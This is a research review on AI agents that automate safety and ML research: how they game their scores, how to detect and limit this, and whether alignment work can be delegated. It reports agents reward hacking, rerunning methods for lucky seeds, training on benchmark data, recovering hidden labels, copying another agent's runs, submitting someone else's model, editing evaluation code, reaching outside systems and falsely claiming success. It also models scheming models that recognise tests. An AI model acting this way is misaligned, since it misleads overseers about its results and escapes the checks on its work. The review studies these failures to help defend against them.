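Both companies measured themselves, and nobody outside had checked the figures when they came out. An outside review can change how convincing such evidence looks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. METR also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

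Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has since said it will give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. According to Globaia, METR examined Anthropic from inside between August and October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews, and estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast. That estimate doesn't confirm the 26% figure or show how much faster research goes when nobody has specified the task.

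## How research agents game their scores

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, but their agents had no score to raise. In loops with a score, researchers who check for reward hacking usually find some. Agents have broken explicit rules, but much of the false progress in a loop comes from luck.

### How repeated scoring creates false gains

Suppose an agent tests 150 versions of a chat model that are all equally good, each refusing 79% of jailbreaks in the long run. On 500 test prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 150 measurements will be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average, so the winning version will appear to refuse almost 84%. With 2,000 prompts, the false gain would be half as large. It is also smaller in practice because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts.

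Luck of this kind grows slowly with the number of attempts. If researchers choose k methods in advance and test them all on n examples, the probability that any measured score (on a scale from 0 to 1) is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The largest likely error is roughly proportional to √(log k / n), so increasing the number of methods, k, from 100 to 10,000 raises it by only about 40%.

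This calculation no longer holds when someone uses earlier scores to design later methods, as every research loop does. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses this problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It shows that the false gain can grow in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n test examples. Making four times as many submissions can therefore double the false gain, and offsetting that increase takes four times as much test data.

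In their proof, a contestant who knows nothing has to predict n coin flips. The contestant submits k random sets of guesses, keeps those that were right at least half the time, and combines them by majority vote. The kept sets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, a rough calculation puts the vote's score at about 56% after 250 submissions and 61% after 1,000, while the single best of 1,000 sets would score only about 52.6%. On new coin flips, the vote and the individual sets would all be right half the time.

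Real competitions often turn out much better than this worst case. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on photo quality, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, and found little overfitting. They suggest that people learn little about the hidden answers if they only check whether a new submission scores well above their previous best. A research loop's keep-or-discard rule is similar, but it usually accepts any improvement, and the log preserves every score for the agent to use later. The Kaggle teams also averaged nine submissions each, while the five agents of Chen and colleagues typically scored about 150 methods per problem.

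Pass-or-fail checks are also vulnerable to repeated attempts, because a search that makes enough attempts near a limit will eventually get one through by luck. When Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten harms at once in a 72-billion-parameter model, the winning method passed the check on excessive refusals by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. They acknowledge that the measurement behind this result is noisy.

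Gaming a score requires neither a language model nor dishonesty. In *Claudini*, the classical optimiser Optuna used a few random sequences to tune published attacks. The loss on those sequences kept falling long after the loss on held-out sequences had stopped improving.

### Lucky seeds and larger budgets

Some agents went further and deliberately searched for lucky results. In the first *Claudini* run against OpenAI's safeguard model, the agent ran out of legitimate improvements after about 95 of its 100 versions. It then tried many random seeds, started new attacks from the best earlier suffix, and made the suffix longer than the rules allowed. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks worked no better on held-out queries. The result that Panfilov and colleagues reported for the run came from version 53, so it was not affected.

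In the most extreme case, one of the weak-to-strong agents trained models with many seeds, picked the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Averaging the final method's scores over new seeds would reveal some of the luck in its score, but not the part that comes from fitting the test questions.

Resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score was also the most common form of cheating that Chen and colleagues found. Their monitors flagged 39 methods (2.4% of the total), and 26 of them were such reruns. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three for its problem, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked well.

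### Shortcuts that a held-out test can miss

In *Claudini*, GPT-5.5 took at most eight attempts to find that it could lower the loss by starting its search with the random target sequence already inside the suffix. This was within the rules but didn't improve the attack algorithm, so Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to stop and left the result out of their main comparison.

The held-out sequences didn't expose the shortcut, and more of them wouldn't have helped, because it works equally well on any random sequence. Its loss on them was 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the best method in the main comparison. The prompt-injection test on Meta-SecAlign exposed the problem because it used a different task. The shortcut did worse there than a published attack tuned with Optuna, while the best GPT-5.5 method without the shortcut did better than that attack.

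Wen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their mathematics and coding tasks. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. In coding, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would give away the labels, but the agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right. Agents also ran the solutions to see whether they worked.

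Some of these ways to get the right labels would be sensible in ordinary work, but they defeat the purpose of this experiment. Methods that used patterns in the data also scored well on the harder questions that Wen and colleagues had set aside to test generalisation, presumably because those questions contained the same patterns.

The agents also used the scores that the server returned to recover the hidden test labels of the five examples they were least sure about. Five labels have little effect on the score for a large test set, but keeping the labels out of the sandbox was not enough to protect them. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others.

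An agent can also try to improve its score by using another agent's work. During one *Claudini* run, GPT-5.5 found a Claude run on the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The GPT-5.5 run was meant to test how well an agent does without the library of published attacks, so the copied work could have spoiled the comparison. Panfilov and colleagues stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

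### Training on the test

Chen and colleagues did not allow their agents to use benchmark data, but ten of the 39 flagged methods used training data that imitated a benchmark. In eight of the 39, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some methods belong to more than one category. None of the methods in these two groups reached the top three.

Cheating was more common in *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to train a small model for one benchmark. A judge model flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. Some agents trained directly on the benchmark, and others copied its questions into data they called synthetic. Agents also wrote training examples aimed at the questions their model had failed, or used public datasets that contained material derived from the benchmark. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures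 and submitted the developer's finished model instead.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may be true, but their results are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a close second in performance and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the weaker agents, had several.

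Some violations may have been mistakes. The test questions for the benchmark on calling software functions are available online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them, apparently by mistake. In another run, the same model wrote that it must not use OpenAI's paid interface to generate training data, then did so about four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts. Rank and colleagues think the rule had dropped out of the text the model could still see. Both violations invalidate the benchmark result. A correct label would prevent the first, and an access key that works only for scoring would prevent the second even if the model could no longer see the rule.

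Several of these agents broke the rules only after honest attempts had stopped working. If that pattern is general, the last hours of a long run need the closest checking, and ending a run when progress stalls would prevent some rule-breaking as well as save computing power, but nobody has tested this.

### Planted shortcuts

To measure how often agents take a shortcut when one is available, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three artificial prediction tasks. In one of them, many records come from the same source, such as a user or device, and the value to predict is

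y = β·x + bₑ + noise

Here x is the list of measured features, β is the pattern a legitimate method can learn, and bₑ is an offset specific to source e. An agent can predict the public test values very well by looking up each source's average in the training data. The hidden test contains only new sources, so the lookup is useless there.

Across seven agents, the judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. By task, it was 82.5% on the one with repeated sources, 72.5% on one with near-duplicate records, and 16.3% on one whose labels were coin flips. On the two tasks that had a real pattern to learn, prediction error rose from the public to the hidden test by a median of 1.005 in runs judged to be hacking and 0.012 in the others.

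The 57.1% is not comparable with the 2.4% that Chen and colleagues found, because their monitors looked for attempts to cheat, whereas the judges in *BAITBENCH* also counted ordinary optimisation that ended in a method that fails on new data. In half of the runs, nobody had told the agent to avoid such methods. The sample log in the instructions lists "try target mean by group" among its example experiments, which is roughly the shortcut in the first task. An agent that used it there may have believed it was doing the job.

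The other half of the runs are stronger evidence because their instructions explicitly warned against leakage, duplicates and repeated sources. The hacking rate was still 54.0%, only 6.2 points lower than without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points with the warning, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made little difference (56.3% with this step, 55.6% without). Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut in about a third of the runs in which it used it, but submitted the solution anyway.

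In small trials of Karpathy's original autoresearch, by contrast, Prasad and colleagues saw none of five agents cheat, even when the agents were given impossible targets or told that funding depended on the result. They credit autoresearch's clear instructions and its strict procedure for logging experiments. That can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions in *BAITBENCH* follow the same template. A more likely explanation is that autoresearch has no easy shortcut and offers many small gains that agents can make without cheating. If so, removing shortcuts from a task may prevent more cheating than warning agents about them.

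Specific prohibitions may work better than general warnings. When Prasad and colleagues removed four rules from PostTrainBench, including the ban on training on test data, four of five runs cheated. None of the four runs they list with the rules in place cheated. The runs used different models and time limits, so this is only weak evidence.

### Hidden tests and fresh data

A hidden test is the best defence against luck and fitting particular questions, if researchers use it rarely. Each time they use it to choose between methods, it becomes a little less reliable, because their choices start to fit the hidden questions too. The test doesn't protect against a shortcut that also works on the hidden questions, as GPT-5.5 and the weak-to-strong agents showed.

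Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the finished methods on new datasets. These should come from a different source, since otherwise they may contain the same accidental patterns as the original data. This takes more work than setting aside a fifth of the existing data, and for some safety problems there may be no second dataset. The testing also has to happen after the search, because if the agent receives scores on the new data, researchers will soon need another dataset.

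### Limits on submissions and scores

Wen and colleagues found that capping how often agents could submit work for scoring suppressed the hacks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. A limit that strict would remove most of the feedback that makes a loop useful. With any practical cap, the agents just planned their submissions more carefully.

Blum and Hardt propose limiting the information in each reply instead. Their method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. Small lucky differences then stay hidden, and with a suitable margin the error is at most proportional to

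(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions k now appears only inside a logarithm. Ignoring the constant, the error bound for 1,000 submissions on 4,000 examples is about 0.16, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee. The Ladder did much better in a simulation with 4,000 labels, where an adapted version of the coin-flip strategy produced only a small bias.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. Nine agents that share their findings are much like one contestant with nine accounts, so it would make sense to give the whole team a single Ladder. But the agents would no longer see small real improvements, and many of their findings are small improvements. Wen et al. and Chen et al. both returned a score for every valid submission, and nobody seems to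 have tried the Ladder in a safety research loop.

How an agent can game its score also depends on what it submits. The weak-to-strong agents submitted predictions for individual test examples, which allowed them to recover labels. Chen and colleagues' agents submitted a trained model and received only total scores, so they had no direct way to recover labels.

### Code review, fixed proposals and isolation

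The code review and frozen proposals that Chen and colleagues used don't help against resubmission, because approved code that matches its description still matches it when resubmitted. Scoring each promising method with several new seeds would be a better defence, though it would use up training time.

Code review is also less reliable at catching data that imitates a benchmark. The benchmarks are public and the agents' briefing names them, so an agent can imitate the questions without opening the test file. A reviewer then has to judge whether the resemblance is deliberate, and the agent has an incentive to make its data sound innocent.

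Isolation by the operating system doesn't depend on anybody's judgement, so an agent can't get around it with a persuasive proposal. This matters because agents may edit the evaluation code to raise their scores, as one did in an earlier version of PostTrainBench. But isolation protects only what the researchers thought to put out of reach, and it can't stop the agent from learning from the scores they choose to return.

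noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached real outside systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them. A loop's permissions should therefore cover only the connections and accounts its experiments need, even when the research looks harmless.

### Reading the record afterwards

Chen and colleagues also checked every agent's full record after the runs, including its written reasoning. Because the records are too long for a model to read at once, a monitor split each one into pieces and rated each piece from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Any piece rated 4 or higher flagged the whole record, which Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed in full. This procedure can catch resubmission, which looks innocent in the code but not in the reasoning. It also counts failed attempts, which gives researchers an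 idea of what agents will try next.

Subtle cheating is harder to judge. On the coin-flip task in *BAITBENCH*, one judge model flagged 11.7% of runs as reward hacking and another flagged 21.0%, although both had access to the hidden-test results. Rank and colleagues give a flagged run the untrained model's score. This removes the reward for cheating if the judge is right, but they warn that their judge may miss violations or flag honest runs.

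The 2.4% is best read as the share of methods in which the monitors found cheating. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and many of the agents stated their intentions openly. Agents that kept plans to cheat out of their written reasoning would be harder to catch, so a low percentage would be much less reassuring.

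## Whether automated search beats human-designed methods

The studies that compared automated search with existing methods allowed the two very different amounts of effort, and the studies differed in how they picked winners.

| Study | Baseline | Effort for the automated search | Effort for the baseline | Rule for picking the winner | Did the result hold elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Classical optimisers on 14 settings | 24 hours of training, three runs | The same | Best score in each run, averaged over the runs | Not tested |
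| Panfilov and colleagues, safety filter | 33 published attacks | Two runs of 100 experiments | Published settings | Highest success on the 40 test queries | Yes, but only on the queries that picked the winner |
| Panfilov and colleagues, random tokens | 25 published attacks, tuned by Optuna | 100 experiments | 100 trials per attack, 2,500 in all | Lowest loss on the search targets | Yes, on new targets, other models and prompt injection |
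| Kramár and colleagues | Probes designed by researchers | About 2,500 designs | Seven variants, hours unknown | Validation data, plus the test sets for the human design | A tie on the test sets |
| Wen and colleagues | Four published methods, tuned by hand | 800 agent-hours | Two people for seven days | Highest score on the chat test | Well on mathematics, about half as well on code |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 written ideas | About 150 scored methods per problem | Up to eight hours per idea, no results | Leaderboard, then a held-out benchmark | Yes, though sometimes by less |

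The results were close where both sides could test and revise. TPE and the code-editing agent with Claude Opus 4.6 had the same training time, and the Google DeepMind researchers tried several probes of their own before choosing one. The agents clearly beat people who had much less feedback, as in the week of hand-tuning, or none, as with the written ideas. These results are good evidence of what a laboratory can gain from an autonomous loop, but much weaker evidence that agents have better ideas than researchers.

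To test that, a study would have to give people the same scoring server, processors and number of attempts as the agents, then score each side's chosen method once on a hidden test. None of the studies in the table did this, probably because of the cost. At the rates Chen and colleagues report, five researchers working 48 hours each would cost $36,000 per failure, compared with about $960 for five agents. For a laboratory that only wants a working method, this difference may matter more than whether people or agents have better ideas.

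### The luck in a winning score

A winning score is partly luck, and the side with more attempts benefits more from it. If 150 methods are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be about 8 points (2.6 standard deviations) too high. The best of seven such scores will be about 4 points too high, so the side with 150 attempts will lead by about 4 points even though its methods are no better.

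Chen and colleagues trained each human idea with three random seeds, which is good practice but makes this imbalance worse. Averaging three runs cuts the noise from 3 points to about 1.7, so luck would raise the best of the seven human scores by only a little over 2 points. The agents' advantage from luck would then be nearly 6 points.

Luck makes up a smaller share of the winner's lead when the methods really differ in quality. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τ that of the methods' true quality, and both are normally distributed, then for 150 methods

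winner's lead over the average ≈ 2.6 × √(σ² + τ²)

share of that lead due to luck = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

With σ = 3 and τ = 3, the winner appears to lead the average by 11 points, and half of that lead is luck. With τ = 6, it appears to lead by about 17 points, of which only 3.5 are luck. This bias is therefore smaller when a search tries very different methods than when it makes small variations on a single method, as agents often do late in a run.

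On jailbreaks, the agents beat the best human idea by 57 points, a lead far too large to be luck. On deception, they led by only 14 points, so a few points of luck would matter more.

Chen and colleagues took the most care to correct for this bias, because they did not use the Petri audits to choose anything. This supports their claim that the methods make models safer, but the comparison with human ideas still uses the scores the agents were trying to raise.

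Wen and colleagues made no correction on the chat task, so their results on mathematics and code are more reliable. Panfilov and colleagues used the test queries to choose the best methods against the safety filter. They were stricter when they compared agents on random tokens, where they took each agent's version with the lowest loss on the search targets and measured its loss on new targets.

| Search method | Loss on search targets | Loss on new targets |
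|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, without its shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Optuna on the strongest published attack | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| The same published attack, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, and it shows only two of the four agents clearly beating classical tuning with Optuna. Opus and Kimi are still far ahead, but GPT-5.5's lead is small compared with the spread of the individual losses (a standard deviation of more than 1), and GLM-5.1 did worse than Optuna.

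In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, the bias largely cancels out. Random search started many more experiments than TPE, but over half of them crashed. Excluding crashes, most methods had between 240 and 290 usable scores per run, so luck should help them about equally. Their winning scores are still somewhat too good, but the ranking should be fair.

Retraining a loop's ten best methods with five new seeds each would remove part of the bias and cut noise of 3 points to about 1.3. At half an hour per run, this would take only 25 processor-hours.

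### Why a classical optimiser tied in one study and lost in another

Ferreira and colleagues found that TPE did as well as the best coding agent. But Panfilov and colleagues found that an agent using the same model, Opus 4.6, reached a loss less than a tenth of Optuna's on the search targets. Optuna uses TPE by default, so both studies probably compared agents with much the same optimiser.

The optimiser searched a different space in each study. In the autoresearch task, Karpathy had already built a good training script, and the 14 settings covered most of what was worth changing in a five-minute run. The agent could rewrite the whole script, but this left little room for further improvement.

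In the attack experiment, Optuna tuned one published attack at a time. It could change the learning rate or the number of restarts, but it couldn't add a component from another paper. The agent could combine attacks, and by its sixth version it had merged the ADC attack with a gradient-scaling trick called LSGM. That version beat Optuna's best result from 2,500 trials.

The agent's next big improvement built on a failed experiment. Version 19 changed how ADC adds up its losses and had a loss of 9.1, compared with about 0.5 for the best version at the time. Because the scaffold kept every method in the library, the agent could later merge this change with version 6 to create version 26, which led to the best attack of the run. A loop that restores the old file after every failed experiment could easily have lost the change.

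So the studies' findings are compatible. Classical optimisers do well when a good method already exists and only its numerical settings remain to be chosen, while agents do well when the useful changes require new code. Optuna could search some of the same designs as the agent if someone wrote one program with a switch for every component of the 33 attacks. But that person would have to make all the components work together, which is much of what the agent did.

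The agent also made 46 variants of version 26 that changed only hyperparameters, which an optimiser might have tuned better. Panfilov and colleagues ran Optuna only on published attacks, so nobody knows how quickly it would have tuned the agent's own design. Pelleriti and colleagues got good results by handing half-finished programs to a classical optimiser, which suggests that doing the same with the agent's designs is worth trying.

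The language model in such a hybrid may not have to be large. When Ferreira and colleagues let a model with 0.8 billion parameters choose 10% of the experiments and CMA-ES the rest, they got 0.9744 bits per byte, close to the 0.9739 they got with Opus 4.6 choosing 30%. But the small model's score was the best from ten combinations of model size and percentage, most of them run only twice, so it was probably partly luck. The small model was also useless at editing code, so it could only help with the tuning.

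### Whether agents improve the training algorithm

In *AI4AI-Bench* (August 2026), Chi, Li and colleagues asked whether agents that improve a model change how it learns or only how the training run is set up. They collected ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training or model-editing algorithm. An agent has four hours on one processor to rewrite the code and can test its ideas on a quick substitute score. The researchers then run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measure the result with an evaluator the agent never sees.

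This design removes most of the bias from repeated scoring, because the agent can't use the final measure to choose its submission. The baseline is the repository's own code, run on the same hardware with the same time limit. Chi and colleagues point out that this baseline isn't a human expert's attempt, so the benchmark doesn't show how agents compare with people given the same four hours.

To combine ten different measures, they put each result on a scale where 0 is a model that knows nothing about the task, 0.1 is the original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result. For a measure x where higher is better, a submission that beats the baseline scores

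0.1 + 0.9 × (x − baseline) / (perfect − baseline)

The mean over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent left the repository worse than it found it or produced no usable model.

Chi and colleagues stress that even the best system closed less than a fifth of the distance to a perfect result. Perfection is often impossible, so this result is better than it sounds. In one task, the agent improves the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves 12.7% of a set of programming problems. To score 0.25, the agent would have to more than double this, to about 27%. The number of systems that beat the original code is easier to interpret, and it varies widely between tasks. Of the 29 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, 27 beat the original code on pruning, which removes weights from a model to make it smaller,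 but only two did so on the programming task.

Another language model classified 141 of the 263 submissions as changing only things like training time, hyperparameters or which checkpoint to keep, rather than the learning process itself. The other 122 changed the loss, the update rule, the data or the source of supervision, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. The stronger systems made these changes to the learning process more often, so the difference in scores may partly reflect the strength of the system.

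As reasoning effort increased from the lowest to the highest setting, the share of agents that changed the learning process rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to these bolder changes. But among the agents running in Codex, the median number of test evaluations also rose from 4 to 16, so some of the improvement may come from more attempts.

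The largest gains came from replacing the original approach with another known one. One repository uses reinforcement learning to train a model to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the resulting model solves 17% of the test boards. Several agents instead generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves, which raised the share solved to 100%. On pruning, one agent added two stages of training after removing the weights, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell from 53.4 to about 13. The original method does no training, so this drop is little evidence that the agent found a better way to choose which weights to remove.

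These were sensible engineering decisions, and in each case the agent first built a tool to measure the problem. Chi and colleagues conclude that current agents mostly recover a competent default and don't yet design anything better. Their results fit that conclusion, although a competent default would still be useful to a laboratory with a mediocre training script.

### How new the methods are

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, tried to measure novelty directly. They took six standard machine-learning tasks, including image classification and forecasting, and collected 327 entries for human methods. With the help of language models and human experts, they divided the methods for each task into parts and listed the options that people had used for each part. The distance of an agent's method a from human work is then

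d(a) = min over h of Σᵥ [xᵥ(a) ≠ xᵥ(h)]

Here h runs over the human methods, xᵥ is the option a method uses for part v, and the bracket is 1 if the two options differ and 0 if they are the same. A distance of 0 means at least one human method uses all the same options.

Of the agents' methods, 45.3% had a distance of 0 and another 28.4% had a distance of 1. Each agent could submit up to ten solutions per task, but the median run covered only 3.5 different designs. These results agree with the safety studies, where agents mostly recombined published attacks, refined the dominant approach to each alignment failure, or gradually moved towards self-training.

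Yang and colleagues also report that 96.8% of the agents' methods lie within the human design space. This figure understates the agents' originality, because a method counts as inside even if it uses a completely new option for an existing part. A more informative figure is the share of individual choices that no human method had made, which was only 4.7%, but it is hard to judge without a human comparison. Many human papers also change one part of an existing method. Measuring each paper's distance from its predecessors would show whether agents are more conservative than people.

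In 10 of 72 runs, the agents matched or beat the best human result. Eight of the ten were on one task, classifying emotions in text, and four of those eight won by less than half a percentage point. The agents saw their test score after each submission and the study counts their best score, so some of these wins may be luck. The human record on that task is the best of 24 collected results, so luck probably raised both scores. All ten methods used an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models and is one of the most reliable ways to gain a little accuracy.

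Departing from human designs rarely helped. The exception was on weather data, where the best agent differed from every human method in at least three parts and had an error 4.6% lower than the human record. None of the 23 solutions outside the design space came in the top quarter for its task.

Studies differ on how much agents depend on human work. The library of published attacks greatly helped Panfilov and colleagues' agents. When Yang and colleagues supplied papers and code, performance improved in 20 comparisons and fell in 15, a difference that could easily be chance. But the agents opened only 5.4% of this material, and only two of the 60 runs with internet access included a search for existing methods for the task. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the effect of a library that agents mostly ignored. The attack library was much harder to ignore because it consisted of working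 programs with scores attached, and the agent was instructed to improve on them.

The agents may also have learned the standard methods in training, and withholding papers can't remove that dependence on human work. On a safety problem with few published methods, agents would have much less to recombine, with or without a library of papers.

A few ideas surprised researchers, such as Overlap Density in Wen and colleagues' work and GPT-5.5's shortcut in *Claudini*, but neither of these became the best method in its study. Surprise is also a loose standard for novelty, since an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts can surprise people, and Overlap Density is arguably such a combination.

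### Whether the scaffold sets the limit

Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the scaffold partly explains the lack of new ideas. If they are right, the models are more capable than the results so far suggest.

A comparison by Yang and colleagues gives this some support. GPT-5.5 produced far less conventional methods in a research scaffold called MLEvolve than in OpenAI's Codex. In Codex, at least 68% of the methods differed from the nearest human method in no more than one part. In MLEvolve, only 16% did, and 57% differed in at least three parts.

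The unconventional methods weren't better, though. MLEvolve's average rank among 13 entries was 10 without the supplied papers and 12 with them, while Codex averaged about 10 either way. Chen and colleagues also got mixed results when they forced their agents to be original. A scaffold can apparently make a model try more unusual methods without making it better at predicting which will work.

Other evidence suggests that performance depends little on which good scaffold is used. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares a new human-designed research agent with six others, including Karpathy's autoresearch, on 18 machine-learning tasks. The new agent came first, but the differences between the leaders were small compared with the variation between random seeds. However, all the tasks involved raising a score, so they may reward the same incremental work whatever the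 scaffold.

Reasoning effort also complicates the question. In *AI4AI-Bench*, the average score within Codex more than doubled from the lowest effort to the highest, with no change of scaffold. The models evidently could make deeper changes to a training algorithm but often didn't at low effort. A similar test on the attack problem would give Opus 4.6 the same library and computing budget but let it run partial attacks and examine individual failures. If it still produced only recombinations, the scaffold would be a much less convincing explanation.

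## Which safety research can be delegated

Agents have made clear progress mainly on safety problems for which people had first built a score that a program could compute. Few researchers dispute that agents can do this kind of work, but researchers disagree about how much of alignment research is of this kind and whether anyone should trust agents with the rest.

### The case for delegating scored work

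Wen and colleagues conclude from their weak-to-strong experiments that automated research on outcome-gradable problems is already practical. They want people to choose the models, data and metric while agents search for methods that raise the score. Agents could also answer questions that researchers rarely have the resources to settle, such as how far a research direction gets with a given amount of compute, or which implementation details matter. The agents' logs would record the failed attempts that papers usually leave out.

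Delegating fuzzier work would require a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision. Anthropic gives the example of scoping research projects, where people's unreliable judgements would replace the weak teacher's labels. Anthropic also warns that its results don't mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, had made a broader case in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He argued that, as in OpenAI's 2023 plan, people would only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they have reason to trust with it. Researchers could still read and understand what the model did, because it would work at a human level in their own field.

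Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year trying. But he thinks researchers can make a lot of progress without solving them, because many areas are already measurable. The metric "performance gap recovered" measures progress on weak-to-strong supervision, automated audits measure how well a finished model behaves, and automated red teaming tests the safeguards around a model that may be untrustworthy. For other problems, researchers could write a marking scheme and revise it until agents find it hard to game. Agents that lack research taste could try many ideas and replicate the interesting results.

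This plan relies heavily on the people who design the scores, and the earlier cases suggest that designing them is hard. Wen and colleagues tried hard to prevent shortcuts, yet agents found ways around the weak teacher on two of the three tasks. A score for production use would also have to reflect whether a method runs efficiently on the available hardware and fits the company's existing software, which is hard to express as a number.

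Agents could also help design evaluations, but Bowkis and colleagues see a particular danger in this because a flawed metric affects every method that agents later select with it, not just the results of one method.

### Errors that reviewers don't notice

Bowkis and colleagues consider a programme in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is safe. The programme produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibilities that agents sabotage the programme or that nobody finds a way to align the next model. They argue that even agents that don't intend to deceive anybody could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

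Human scientists also make errors that their whole field fails to notice. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity persuaded them otherwise. Physics could recover from this mistake, but an overly optimistic alignment assessment may not be exposed until a dangerous model is deployed.

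This argument is weaker for today's models, because companies discover faults after release and correct many of them in the next version. Leike reports that Claude's audit results improved greatly between May and November 2025, and that simple additions to the training data and rewards removed nearly all of one serious kind of misbehaviour. The argument applies to models that could do catastrophic harm before anyone could correct them. Researchers disagree about how much experience with weaker models will help with these more dangerous ones.

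Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in automated research to be harder to find than those in human research. The most important is probably optimisation pressure: agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, but not the ones that reviewers miss.

Suppose a set of papers contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. Training then removes all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find only 5 errors, so the research seems ten times as reliable as before, but they still miss 45.

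Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, and the model can tell from the name that it is being tested. A reviewer may spot the file name, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they may recognise a test from clues that no human reviewer would check for.

The volume of research creates another problem. People who have to review thousands of results will hurry, and a larger body of evidence can contain more complicated connections that they miss. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same errors. Finally, a solution for a superintelligent system might rest on concepts or arguments that people can't follow even with unlimited time for review.

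A reader's reply to Leike's post adds that people can't separate the fuzzy judgements from the rest of the work and check only those. An agent running a routine experiment also decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to organise the code. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about automated red teaming, which looks crisp but requires an agent to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. Leike's observation that taste takes up little of a researcher's time may therefore understate how much judgement the work involves.

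These reasons are plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether errors in automated alignment research are harder to find. Most of the current examples that Bowkis and colleagues cite are errors that people found. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study also had no trouble finding the faults in two agent-written papers, but they had spent months on the same questions, and reviewers without that preparation might have missed more.

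### Ten studies with one flaw

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of papers even if each one is sound. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose a company starts with a 20% probability that its new model is scheming. Each of ten studies runs a test that a well-behaved model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would manage this with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the model is scheming is

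(0.2 × 0.00098) / (0.2 × 0.00098 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.02%

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model can't tell a test from real work, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, a scheming model recognises every test and passes all ten. The probability that a scheming model passes them all is then

0.9 × 0.00098 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the model is scheming becomes

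(0.2 × 0.101) / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.5%

That is about a hundred times the first estimate.

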